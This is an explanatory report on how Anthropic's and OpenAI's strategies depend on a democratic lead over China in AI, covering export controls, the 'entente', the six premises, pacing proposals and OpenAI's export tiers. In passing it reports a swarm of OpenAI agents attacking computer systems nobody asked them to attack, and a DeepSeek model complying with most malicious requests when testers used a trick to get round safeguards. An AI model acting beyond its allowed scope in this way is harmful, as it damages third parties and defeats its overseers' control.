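# The democratic-lead assumption in frontier AI developers' strategies

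## What a democratic lead in AI means

A democratic lead in artificial intelligence means that the United States and its allies have more capable AI, or more of the means to build it, than China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI companies, have published strategies that depend on such a lead. Anthropic wants democracies to stay ahead of China, and OpenAI wants AI built on democratic terms to spread worldwide. In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that a coalition of democracies gain an advantage in powerful AI, deny rivals the inputs needed to build it, and offer the benefits to states that join. He called this an "entente". The physicist Max Tegmark notes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, uses the same word, and that others privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush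 China".

### Developers, chips and other basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the clearest cases. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, also covers Meta and xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. The group is small because the work is expensive. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, describes it as a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". China gets far more attention in this debate than any other authoritarian state because, according to Anthropic's policy paper on the competition, *2028* (2026), it is the only country besides the United States with well-funded laboratories trying to build frontier models.

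Compute means the advanced chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the computing those chips supply. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and uses huge numbers of chips for long periods. Running the finished model also requires chips, so a country's stock of them limits both how capable a model its companies can train and how many copies they can run. Skilled researchers, data, electricity and better algorithms also matter, but a government can stop chips at a border much more easily than ideas, and a few firms control the hardest steps in chipmaking.

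Nvidia, in California, designs the chips that most AI developers use. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Kyle Chan (2026) put Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023 at 90 per cent or more. He also described how the first Trump administration used such firms as a point of control, cutting the Chinese company Huawei off from TSMC's factories and keeping ASML's best machines out of China. Chinese chipmakers have since had to make advanced chips on older deep ultraviolet machines, which need several passes to print each fine pattern. The extra passes spoil more of the chips and make the rest more expensive.

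These measures are export controls, which are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or access to them abroad. The Biden administration widened them in October 2022 and again in 2023 to restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Chinese developers have got around the controls, chiefly by using smuggled chips and renting computing power in data centres outside China. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington in September 2026 to crack down on both practices.

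Developers can catch up with a stronger model through distillation. They send it many questions and train their own model on the answers, which cheaply gives their model some of the stronger one's abilities. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this to American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Chan agrees that the campaigns are serious but thinks they do not fully explain how good Chinese models have become, since Chinese researchers also publish real innovations.

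An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, so anyone can run or modify it. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Many of the best-known Chinese models are open-weight.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing much of the work of building their more capable successors, though people in the industry differ in how strictly they use the term. In September 2026, Lehane wrote that the fully autonomous kind, with AI driving generation after generation on its own, was not happening. That same month, Amodei (2026) used the term more loosely in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and said that it had begun across the industry. Both kinds bear on loss of control, which means AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot stop or reverse. Anthropic's *When AI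 builds itself* explains that if AI systems can fully build their own successors, it becomes far more important that people secure, monitor and shape those systems well. Amodei cited as a warning sign an incident earlier in 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he worried about a more capable swarm with the same faults.

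### Four things people call a lead

Writers use "leading in AI" to mean at least four things: better models, more compute, wider adoption, and military or political advantage. In *The Race to What?*, a newsletter reply to Amodei, Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a lead would cover, how large it would be, and how long it would last.

Most people take a democratic lead in AI to mean having better models. Analysts usually express the lead as the time by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, which recent estimates put at months rather than years.

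A country can lead in compute without leading by much in models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (spring 2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, and argued that the American advantage that mattered was a larger stock of better chips. The prediction was premature, since Chan still put Chinese models several months behind in April 2026, but the distinction between compute and models is sound. Two countries could have equally good models while one of them runs many times more copies, serves more customers and tries out more ideas. Anthropic thinks trying out more ideas matters most in the long run, because more experiments produce better algorithms, which turn a lead in compute into a lead in models.

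Adoption is a separate contest, and Chan's testimony suggests that it is the one Chinese policymakers care about more. He says they aim to put AI to work in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and have not organised their plans around reaching human-level general AI first. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models, but American companies still earn far more from theirs, so who leads depends on whether one counts downloads or revenue. Anthropic concedes that China could make up for weaker models by using and exporting them faster, and OpenAI's Lehane writes that the United States "cannot win the AI era on capability alone". *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* divides the field into five races and gives the United States a narrow lead in the race for general AI and a much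 shakier position in the other four.

Governments care about a lead in AI because it can bring military or political advantage, but having the best model is not enough to gain that advantage. Armed forces have to buy the system, connect it to their own data and command networks, and trust it enough to use it. Anthropic expects this to happen quickly, with a regime able to field a new capability in "weeks, not years". Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, thinks a three-month gap between models "can disappear quickly" if the other side is better at putting AI into operation. A lead of a few months has real military value if fielding takes weeks, but if it takes years, the rival will have an equally good model before the leader's forces have learned to use the first one.

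Which of the four deserves most weight also depends on how AI develops. Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* describes two cases. If progress is fast and copying is easy, a stock of chips is a temporary advantage at best, and a state's success depends on how quickly its institutions absorb new systems. If progress is slower and bottlenecks persist, control of chips and data centres matters a great deal. The developers combine elements of both cases in their strategies, expecting very fast progress and a lasting chip bottleneck.

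### Narrow and decisive leads

A narrow lead lets its holder use a new capability first for a while. For example, in April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into attacks, to selected partners only. With its help, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. This advantage is useful but temporary. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* says that frontier cyber capability is unlikely to stay with a few American laboratories for long.

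A decisive lead would let its holder set terms for others, because no rival could bear the consequences of refusing. Strategists call this a decisive strategic advantage. The usual account is that AI might produce one through recursive self-improvement. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a "runaway advantage" in which each generation of AI helps design the next, so whoever is ahead when the loop starts pulls further ahead and others may find it hard to catch up.

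A lead of a fixed number of months can become a much larger gap in capability as progress speeds up. If some measure of capability doubles every *d* months and the follower trails by *L* months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*d*. A twelve-month lag is therefore a factor of 2 if capability doubles once a year, and a factor of 16 if it doubles every three months. The formula does not show whether a factor of 16 on any such measure would amount to power over another state.

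Critics doubt that a decisive lead is possible. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* rejects two assumptions behind the idea: that AI development has a clear finish line, and that denying a rival compute can preserve a gap in models. It compares such a lead to the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* attributes the idea of a finish line to the US government, whose 2025 action plan was titled "Winning the AI Race".

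Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line and describes an unending contest for advantage. Yet the future it recommends is closer to a decisive lead than to a narrow one. In that scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and their lead is growing, democracies write the rules for AI, and Washington also has leverage over Beijing on trade and strategy. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei went further and said that a coalition with predominance in powerful AI could "contain" autocracies.

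Safety requires something more modest, which Amodei calls a buffer: the time the leader has to slow down without a rival overtaking it. A buffer can be useful even if it isn't decisive. But the two aims conflict, because a developer that uses three months of its lead for testing shortens it by three months, while a state that wants to dictate terms has every reason to keep the whole lead.

### The six premises

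The two companies differ in emphasis, and neither lists its assumptions. Their combined argument that a democratic lead will make the arrival of powerful AI go better depends on six assumptions.

1. A useful lead exists, or the United States and its allies can build one. It has to be long enough to do something with, and in a kind of capability that matters.
2. Export controls can preserve it. Amodei calls chips and chipmaking tools "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI". In a passage of his September essay that Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes, he says that his proposed measures, if well executed, would widen the American lead significantly over three to five years.
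3. Governments and allies will do their part. Washington has to write the rules and pay for enforcement, and the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea have to hold their own firms to similar limits. Amodei himself wrote in January 2026 that American policymakers had largely rejected what Anthropic was asking for.
4. China will not cancel the lead by theft, sabotage, retaliation or war.
5. The leader will spend some of the lead on safety. In Amodei's recent writing this takes the form of pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow without stopping development.
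6. The leader can control the AI it builds. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says this depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they are willing, or the law obliges them, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

Not everyone who wants a lead needs all six premises. A government that only wants to stop China from dominating AI can do without the fifth, but a developer needs it if it justifies building dangerous technology by the careful work a lead will permit. The premises also tend to fail together. If allies stop enforcing the controls, the second premise fails along with the third, and a lead of only a few weeks leaves little time for safety work, however good the leader's intentions. If the sixth failed, it would matter much less which country had been ahead, even if the other five held. Bauschard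 presses this point against Amodei, asking why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to sweep aside every other source of national strength.

All this matters in a company's safety plan because the company controls little of it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, separates what the company will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that it cannot commit to the second list alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that some items on the second list were unilateral commitments in the earlier policy. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises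 to delay as long as it needs to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Even without a lead, if it has strong evidence that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, it will hold back its own development and deployment as needed until its precautions match theirs. In cases that neither promise covers, it says only that it would strongly consider pausing. The "significant lead" in the policy is a lead over every competitor, including OpenAI and Google, so if the United States were two years ahead of China but another American company were two weeks behind Anthropic, Anthropic would not have a significant lead, and export controls would not change that. Amodei's September plan has three steps, and Anthropic can take only the first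 alone, which is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The second needs the other developers and probably a change in what the law allows them to agree, and the third needs rival governments. Of the six premises, a developer can do most about the last two, by deciding how to use whatever time it has and by working on control. It can help with the first by building good models. The second, third and fourth depend on legislatures, allied governments and Beijing.

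## Anthropic's case for keeping democracies ahead

Anthropic starts from the belief that somebody will build powerful AI soon, whether or not Anthropic does. Amodei defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which can work alone for days or weeks and run as millions of copies, each at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A state that had such a system when its rivals did not would gain a huge military and economic advantage, and a government using one for repression would need far fewer willing police officers and soldiers. Anthropic concludes that democracies should get there first, and that a careful developer does more good by working at the frontier than by staying out. Between October 2024 and December 2026, the company greatly changed its view of how fast democracies should go but kept nearly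 the same demands on chips.

### The entente strategy

Amodei proposed the entente near the end of *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about what AI could do for medicine and poverty. He saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy by default, so democracies would have to make sure that it did. Tegmark's critique, *The Hopium Wars*, quotes the central passage. The coalition would secure its own supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. This should give it "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)". It would then use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick.

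The carrot is a share in the benefits of powerful AI, which the coalition would offer to more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology abroad. As the coalition grew, its worst adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off accepting the offer and giving up the contest. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary on the essay, points out that the United States had already begun to restrict chips. The inducement to stop competing was new, as was the idea of using the same AI to defeat censorship inside autocracies.

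Amodei took the name from a forthcoming RAND paper, which he said laid out roughly the same strategy. Two months later Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, urged Washington to work with allies to "secure democratic advantage in the domain of frontier AI". Jason Matheny, then RAND's president, was one of the four co-authors. In June 2026 Amodei thanked him and Cuéllar for comments on a later essay about the same coalition. The entente looks more like a position Anthropic shares with part of the American foreign-policy world than the company's own invention.

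In the short 2024 passage, Amodei did not say how large the advantage would have to be or how long it would have to last. He gave the lead a purely political and military purpose, and did not suggest that democracies might use the time to build AI more carefully, an idea that later became central to Anthropic's case.

### One power or two

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American models on some tasks and had apparently cost much less to train. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent. Many people took the release as proof that export controls had failed, but Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that it made the controls more important.

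His argument depends on developers reinvesting what they save. They constantly find ways to train a given level of capability more cheaply, and he guessed that the cost was falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's underlying model roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months older, so a much lower price was in line with the trend. But a company that learns to get twice as much from each chip spends the same budget, or a bigger one, on a smarter model instead of buying half as many chips, because smarter models are worth so much more. Efficiency gains therefore don't reduce the demand for chips, and once a technique becomes known, the side with more chips benefits from it too.

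Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. If China could get them too, the world would be "bipolar", with powerful AI on both sides. He did not expect that balance to last, because China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses and, with its large industrial base, might take "a commanding lead on the global stage".

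If China could not get the chips, he argued, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, because only the United States and its allies would have such models. He was unsure whether this would last, but thought it at least possible that the leader could use recursive self-improvement to turn a temporary lead into a durable one. He thought only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips out of China. He admitted that smugglers could move tens of thousands of chips and that a country can hide a billion dollars of trade, but thought a hundred billion would be very hard to hide. In a footnote he added that the aim was to prevent military dominance, not to deny China the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

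The argument is weakest in assuming that a lead in chips produces a lead in models. Developers with fewer chips may still build comparable models, and in May 2026 Anthropic itself put the best American systems only "at least several months" ahead, despite a large lead in compute. The company attributes the small gap to smuggling, rented foreign data centres and distillation. If that explanation is right, the 2025 argument can still hold, but only if controls cover far more than chip sales.

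The DeepSeek essay doesn't discuss safety either. In early 2025, an interviewer for ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, asked Amodei how he had come to favour export controls after warning for years about racing. He answered that the two positions "aren't really opposed", because he mainly worried about a race in which the United States and China are equally matched.

In September 2025 Anthropic applied the same reasoning to its own customers. It barred companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by organisations headquartered in China or other restricted regions. Previously it had barred only access from those regions. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee that December, said that no other frontier developer had gone so far. The ban is one of the few parts of the strategy that the company can carry out without a government's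 help. For the rest it needed the US government, and Chhabra complained that even the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough.

### The fear of autocracy, and a lead to spend

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, Amodei explains why he fears powerful AI in the hands of an autocracy. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse, but fleets of autonomous weapons would not. AI could also read and interpret a whole population's communications, tailor propaganda to each citizen, and plan strategy better than any general staff. A regime with all these capabilities might never fall. Amodei is most worried about the Chinese Communist Party, but he does not trust democratic governments or AI companies with unlimited use of the technology either.

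Amodei therefore also sets limits on how democracies use AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarises his rule that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, but is willing to see AI used to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Autonomous weapons and AI strategists trouble him more, because a democracy may need them for defence, yet they leave too few "fingers on the button". A coup today needs thousands of soldiers to cooperate, but a coup with an army of drones might need only a handful of people with the right passwords.

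The same essay contains the buffer argument. In January 2026 Amodei still thought it unrealistic to stop AI development or slow it substantially. He reasoned that if every company in the democracies agreed to slow down, authoritarian countries would continue, and nobody had a way to make them stop. But he thought a more limited slowdown was possible. Democracies could set autocracies back by a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking tools, then use that buffer to build powerful AI more carefully while staying comfortably ahead. Common rules for companies inside the democracies would address the race among them.

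A lead over China does not protect a cautious company from its American rivals. If it slows down alone, they will use the time to advance. The argument therefore needs both export controls to create the time and domestic law to stop American firms from using it to race each other.

That same month, the Trump administration was moving to loosen the export controls Amodei supported and let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China. He told an interviewer in Davos that this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

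### Two scenarios for 2028

On 14 May 2026 Anthropic published its most detailed case for keeping democracies ahead, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*. The company expects transformative AI to arrive by 2028. It wants the United States and its allies to "lock in" a 12-to-24-month lead before then, and says the chance to do so will not last long.

Anthropic mostly repeats the reasons given in the earlier essays, but adds that a close race makes safety harder on both sides. When rivals are level, it argues, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also argues that Chinese developers are already less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a DeepSeek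 model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are good evidence about misuse, but little evidence about which country's developers would keep control of a much more capable system.

Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts:

- intelligence, meaning who develops the most capable models;
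- domestic adoption, meaning who puts AI to work most effectively in business and government;
- global distribution, meaning whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on;
- resilience, meaning who stays politically stable through the economic upheaval.

It ranks intelligence first because better models also help win customers at home and abroad. It calls resilience important but unfortunately sets it aside. A country that won the other three but fell into political crisis over mass unemployment would have gained very little.

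In the good scenario, the US government closes the gaps in its export controls and pays for enforcement. Chinese chipmakers remain years behind, and all the leading laboratories are American. When one of them makes a leap in 2028 comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies "breathing room" to write rules for the technology. American AI supports most of the world economy, and Chinese companies compete only in a small group of autocracies. Better defences make it harder for Chinese hackers to stay inside Western networks. The lead also attracts allies, who enlarge the market and the coalition, and the larger coalition strengthens the lead.

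In the bad scenario, smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation continue, and Washington loosens its controls. Chinese models trail by only a few months. China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster, and its armed forces break into critical infrastructure in most of the world. Huawei and Alibaba build cheap data centres across poorer countries using older chips, which they can spare because American chips serve the market in China. Their models are second-tier but good enough, and Beijing gains influence wherever governments and businesses depend on them.

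In Anthropic's bad scenario, Chinese models are a few months behind in 2028, which is roughly the lag Anthropic reported at the time of writing. The scenario therefore requires only that this gap persist alongside faster adoption, without any Chinese breakthrough. The accompanying announcement is starker and describes Chinese firms "catching up to the frontier and even overtaking America", which does not happen in the scenario. Anthropic also describes the task as largely one of not squandering an existing advantage. That is fair for compute, but a 12 to 24 month lead in models would be several times the one Anthropic reported, so the current lead would have to grow.

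Anthropic asks policymakers for three things. First, it wants tighter controls and more money for enforcement, covering smuggled chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment, including the servicing that keeps older machines running. Second, to deter distillation attacks, it wants Congress to make clear that they are illegal, and it wants American laboratories to be able to share intelligence about them with one another and with the government. Third, it supports the Trump administration's efforts to export American AI, so that other countries build on American hardware and models before Chinese suppliers establish themselves. The first and third requests are in some tension, because every American-equipped data centre abroad is another place that enforcers must monitor, since a Chinese developer might rent computing power there.

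Anthropic says that it supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts, and that prospects are best when the United States has "a large capabilities advantage". It argues that a lead gives the United States more influence over AI safety in China and elsewhere, but it cites no past negotiation as evidence. A large lead could also make agreement harder, since a government that is far behind may see a safety agreement as an attempt to keep it there.

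The paper does not discuss whether American developers could keep control of the systems they would be racing to build, or how much of the two years they should spend finding out. This is a surprising omission from a company that talks so much about the dangers of its own technology. In the good scenario, the extra time is for writing rules, and nobody slows down.

### What members of the coalition would owe each other

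A month later, Amodei returned to the coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and proposed some institutions for it. The essay, which Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) dates to 10 June, deals mainly with domestic policy, but its final part, on geopolitics, contains his boldest claim about how much a lead is worth. He imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, including 10 million working on military strategy, 10 million making drones and 10 million working on intelligence. He suggests that a country facing it with AI three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Three years is much longer than the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic had just called achievable, so the comparison does not describe the good scenario for 2028.

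Coalition members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and withhold them from adversaries. They would agree on compatible safety tests, so that a company would not have to start again with each member's regulator. Amodei also wants members to defend one another, to produce cyberdefences and AI-powered drones together, and to support one another's economies if AI destroys jobs. Poorer countries would get faster access to AI's benefits, for instance through shared approval of new drugs. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and admit others that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. If some regimes remained committed to repression, the coalition would "contain and outcompete" them.

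The conditions for joining the entente changed between 2024 and June 2026. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, countries earned a share of AI's benefits by supporting a campaign to promote democracy. Under the later proposal, members would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei proposes for the United States: courts or other legitimate overseers able to check autonomous weapons, a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home, and an end to the government's practice of buying bulk personal data that it would otherwise need legal authority to collect. People facing government action would also have a right to advice from AI as capable as the government's own. These conditions make the entente easier to defend, because it no longer rests on the assumption that a democracy will behave well once it is ahead. But Amodei was proposing the safeguards because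 American law lacked them, so on a strict reading the United States, the coalition's leading member, would not yet have qualified.

He also asked for much tougher regulation than before. Outside bodies would test the largest models for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for the ability to automate AI research. The government could block the release of models that failed. But he did not propose that anyone slow down. He wrote that stricter measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon", but that it was best not to adopt them before the evidence justified it.

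### The turn to pacing

Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI companies now "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models' capabilities. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack by OpenAI's swarm of agents, which made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He refused to treat the attack as one company's failure, since milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

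He also said he had not backed the 2023 calls for a pause because developers would have had little use for the time. The models were too weak to seriously deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, researchers could learn a great deal from studying the models. If a slowdown gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability, and they used it well, he believed it could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

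His plan has three steps, though he does not insist on their order.

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and look at how it trains models as well as at the finished product. Amodei's precedent is the bank supervisor who works inside the bank. Pacing depends on this, because no company will hold back for long if it cannot tell whether its competitors are doing the same. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
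2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult for competitors to arrange, so governments would have to support it.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side is complying.

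In January Amodei thought a substantial slowdown would hand the future to autocracies. By September he was asking for one, arguing that the companies could slow down without giving up the American lead. He reconciles the two positions through export controls. In a passage of the essay that Stan quotes, he asks Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", in addition to the crackdown on smuggling and remote access. If such measures slow China more than pacing slows the United States, the United States stays ahead. Chinese commentators quickly objected that he wanted both China's cooperation and its containment, which is an accurate reading of the essay.

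*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turns the plan into an outline for American legislation. Amodei lists risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. The speed limit is the most novel. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the proposal that when a developer has a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait itself and would delay a large training run by six weeks.

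China gets less attention in Part 2. Amodei restates the third step as seeking international coordination on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and welcomes a hotline that the White House had set up with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. He still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, because the benefits are so great, and because he thinks developers can build AI safely. He adds that if Anthropic came to believe they could not, "we would stop". So Anthropic treats control over its own AI as a condition for continuing, which it has not done with any of the other premises.

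Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, reads Part 2 as implying that a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. He thinks the slowdown would have to last many years, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. Whether a year or two is enough depends on how hard alignment is, which is disputed, and Amodei gives little argument for his own estimate.

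The table shows how these documents treat the six premises. "Argued" means Amodei or Anthropic gives reasons for a premise, and "stated" means they assert it or ask for it without much argument.

| Document | 1. A useful lead is possible | 2. Export controls preserve it | 3. Governments and allies act | 4. China does not cancel it | 5. The leader spends it on safety | 6. The leader controls its AI |
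|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, the entente | stated | stated | stated | stated | silent | silent |
| January 2025, DeepSeek | argued | argued | stated | silent | silent | silent |
| January 2026, the buffer | argued | argued | stated, with doubts | silent | argued | argued |
| May 2026, two scenarios | argued | argued | argued | stated | argued in part | silent |
| June 2026, the coalition | stated | stated | argued | stated | silent | stated |
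| September and November 2026, pacing | stated | stated | argued | stated | argued | argued |

None of the documents really argues for the fourth premise. Anthropic relies on a large lead to deter aggression, or on an offer good enough to make rivals stop competing. It does not work through what Beijing might do while the lead is still small but visibly growing.

### A pause that includes China

On 6 December 2026, six days after Part 2, Amodei posted on X about the conditions under which he would support a pause. The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) quotes him as saying that if there were "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China", then "yes, we should do it". He thought such a pause was very unlikely, and even less likely to last long, but said "we should try". He still opposed the United States pausing alone.

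This goes further than Part 2, where he called pausing undesirable as well as infeasible. A pause that bound China would remove his main objection, that autocracies would develop the technology first. It would still delay the benefits, but he now seemed willing to accept that.

Amodei thought a general slowdown was more realistic than a pause. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he expected advanced democracies to regulate their own developers and constrain China through security and export measures. He also expected China to limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's hold on power. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) lists limits on distillation among the measures he favoured.

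In the earlier documents, China slows down because it lacks chips or because the coalition makes it an attractive offer. Here the Party also slows down because it fears for itself, which it could do without trusting Washington or signing an agreement. Amodei estimated that a global pause would give safety researchers at least an extra year or two, about as long as the lead over China that Anthropic had hoped in May to gain by tightening export controls and stopping distillation.

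## OpenAI's case for spreading "democratic AI"

OpenAI shares Anthropic's fear of autocracies having powerful AI, but it pays more attention to whose AI the rest of the world will use. Its leaders argue that most countries will soon build on either American or Chinese technology and will find it hard to switch later, so the United States should build what they call "democratic AI" quickly and sell it widely.

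### From Altman's choice to a "zero-sum race"

In July 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in *Who will control the future of AI?*, told readers of the Washington Post that the world had to choose. Either the United States and its allies would spread AI and its benefits, or authoritarian states would use it to entrench their power, and "there is no third option". He expected authoritarian governments, if they took the lead, to make foreign companies hand over user data, spy on their own citizens in new ways and build better cyberweapons. To prevent this he wanted an American-led coalition, which would need:

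- security good enough to stop hackers stealing models and training data;
- many more data centres and power plants;
- a "commercial diplomacy" policy, with clear rules on export controls, foreign investment, and which chips and code companies may keep abroad;
- new international bodies to set norms for AI, with a role for poorer countries and a continuing dialogue with China.

Amodei proposed his entente less than three months later, and the two coalitions look alike. Both men would use access to AI to attract members. Altman suggested a fund that countries could draw on to build computing capacity if they followed democratic rules for AI. Amodei made military superiority half of his strategy, but Altman did not ask for it.

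That November OpenAI (2024) published an infrastructure plan that included a "North American Compact for AI", open to the countries of the Western Hemisphere. Members would make it easier to share capital, supply chains and talent. The compact could later grow into a worldwide bloc big enough to compete with China's infrastructure alliances, and OpenAI named the United Arab Emirates as a possible partner. OpenAI argued that this was urgent because an estimated $175 billion in global funds was waiting to be invested in AI projects, and whatever the United States failed to attract would go to projects backed by China. Within a year, OpenAI's own American data-centre plans came to more than twice that sum, at over $400 billion over three years.

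OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025), an "economic blueprint" published a week before Donald Trump returned to office, repeated the $175 billion argument and called AI a race that America "can and must win". Lehane told Fox News that the United States was building democratic AI, that China would build the autocratic kind, and that this was "like a zero-sum race".

The blueprint also defines democratic AI as requiring a free and competitive market, and freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit within common safety standards. Governments must not use AI to amass power, control their citizens, or threaten or coerce other states. A coalition that relied on military superiority to get its way would probably violate this last principle. OpenAI was by then working with the US Air Force's research laboratory and the weapons maker Anduril, and it did not explain how the principle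 would bind the American government.

### Five requests to Washington

In March 2025, Lehane (2025) sent the White House OpenAI's proposals for the forthcoming AI Action Plan. DeepSeek had released R1 two months earlier. Lehane thought R1 was no better than several American models, but concluded that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". Amodei had responded to R1 by defending export controls, but they were only part of one of Lehane's five requests.

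**Pre-emption of state law.** State legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year. Lehane wanted Congress to exempt companies that cooperated with federal testers from state rules on frontier-model security. He argued that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, so the laws help China. But the federal scheme would be "purely voluntary", so companies could avoid binding state rules by choosing to join it. Lehane did not estimate how much the state laws would slow companies down.

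**Export rules sorted by country.** In January 2025 the Biden administration had issued the "AI diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced American chips most of them could import. Fortune (2025) reported that the big AI companies all wanted the rule revised, though in different ways. Lehane would have kept the tiers and changed who belonged in them:

| Tier | Who belongs | What they could buy |
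|---|---|---|
| I | Countries that commit to democratic AI principles and are unlikely to let chips leak | American chips without a national cap |
| II | Countries that have failed to stop controlled chips reaching China or its partners | Chips under stricter security, with a route to Tier I |
| III | China and a few countries aligned with it | No advanced chips and no access to democratic AI systems |

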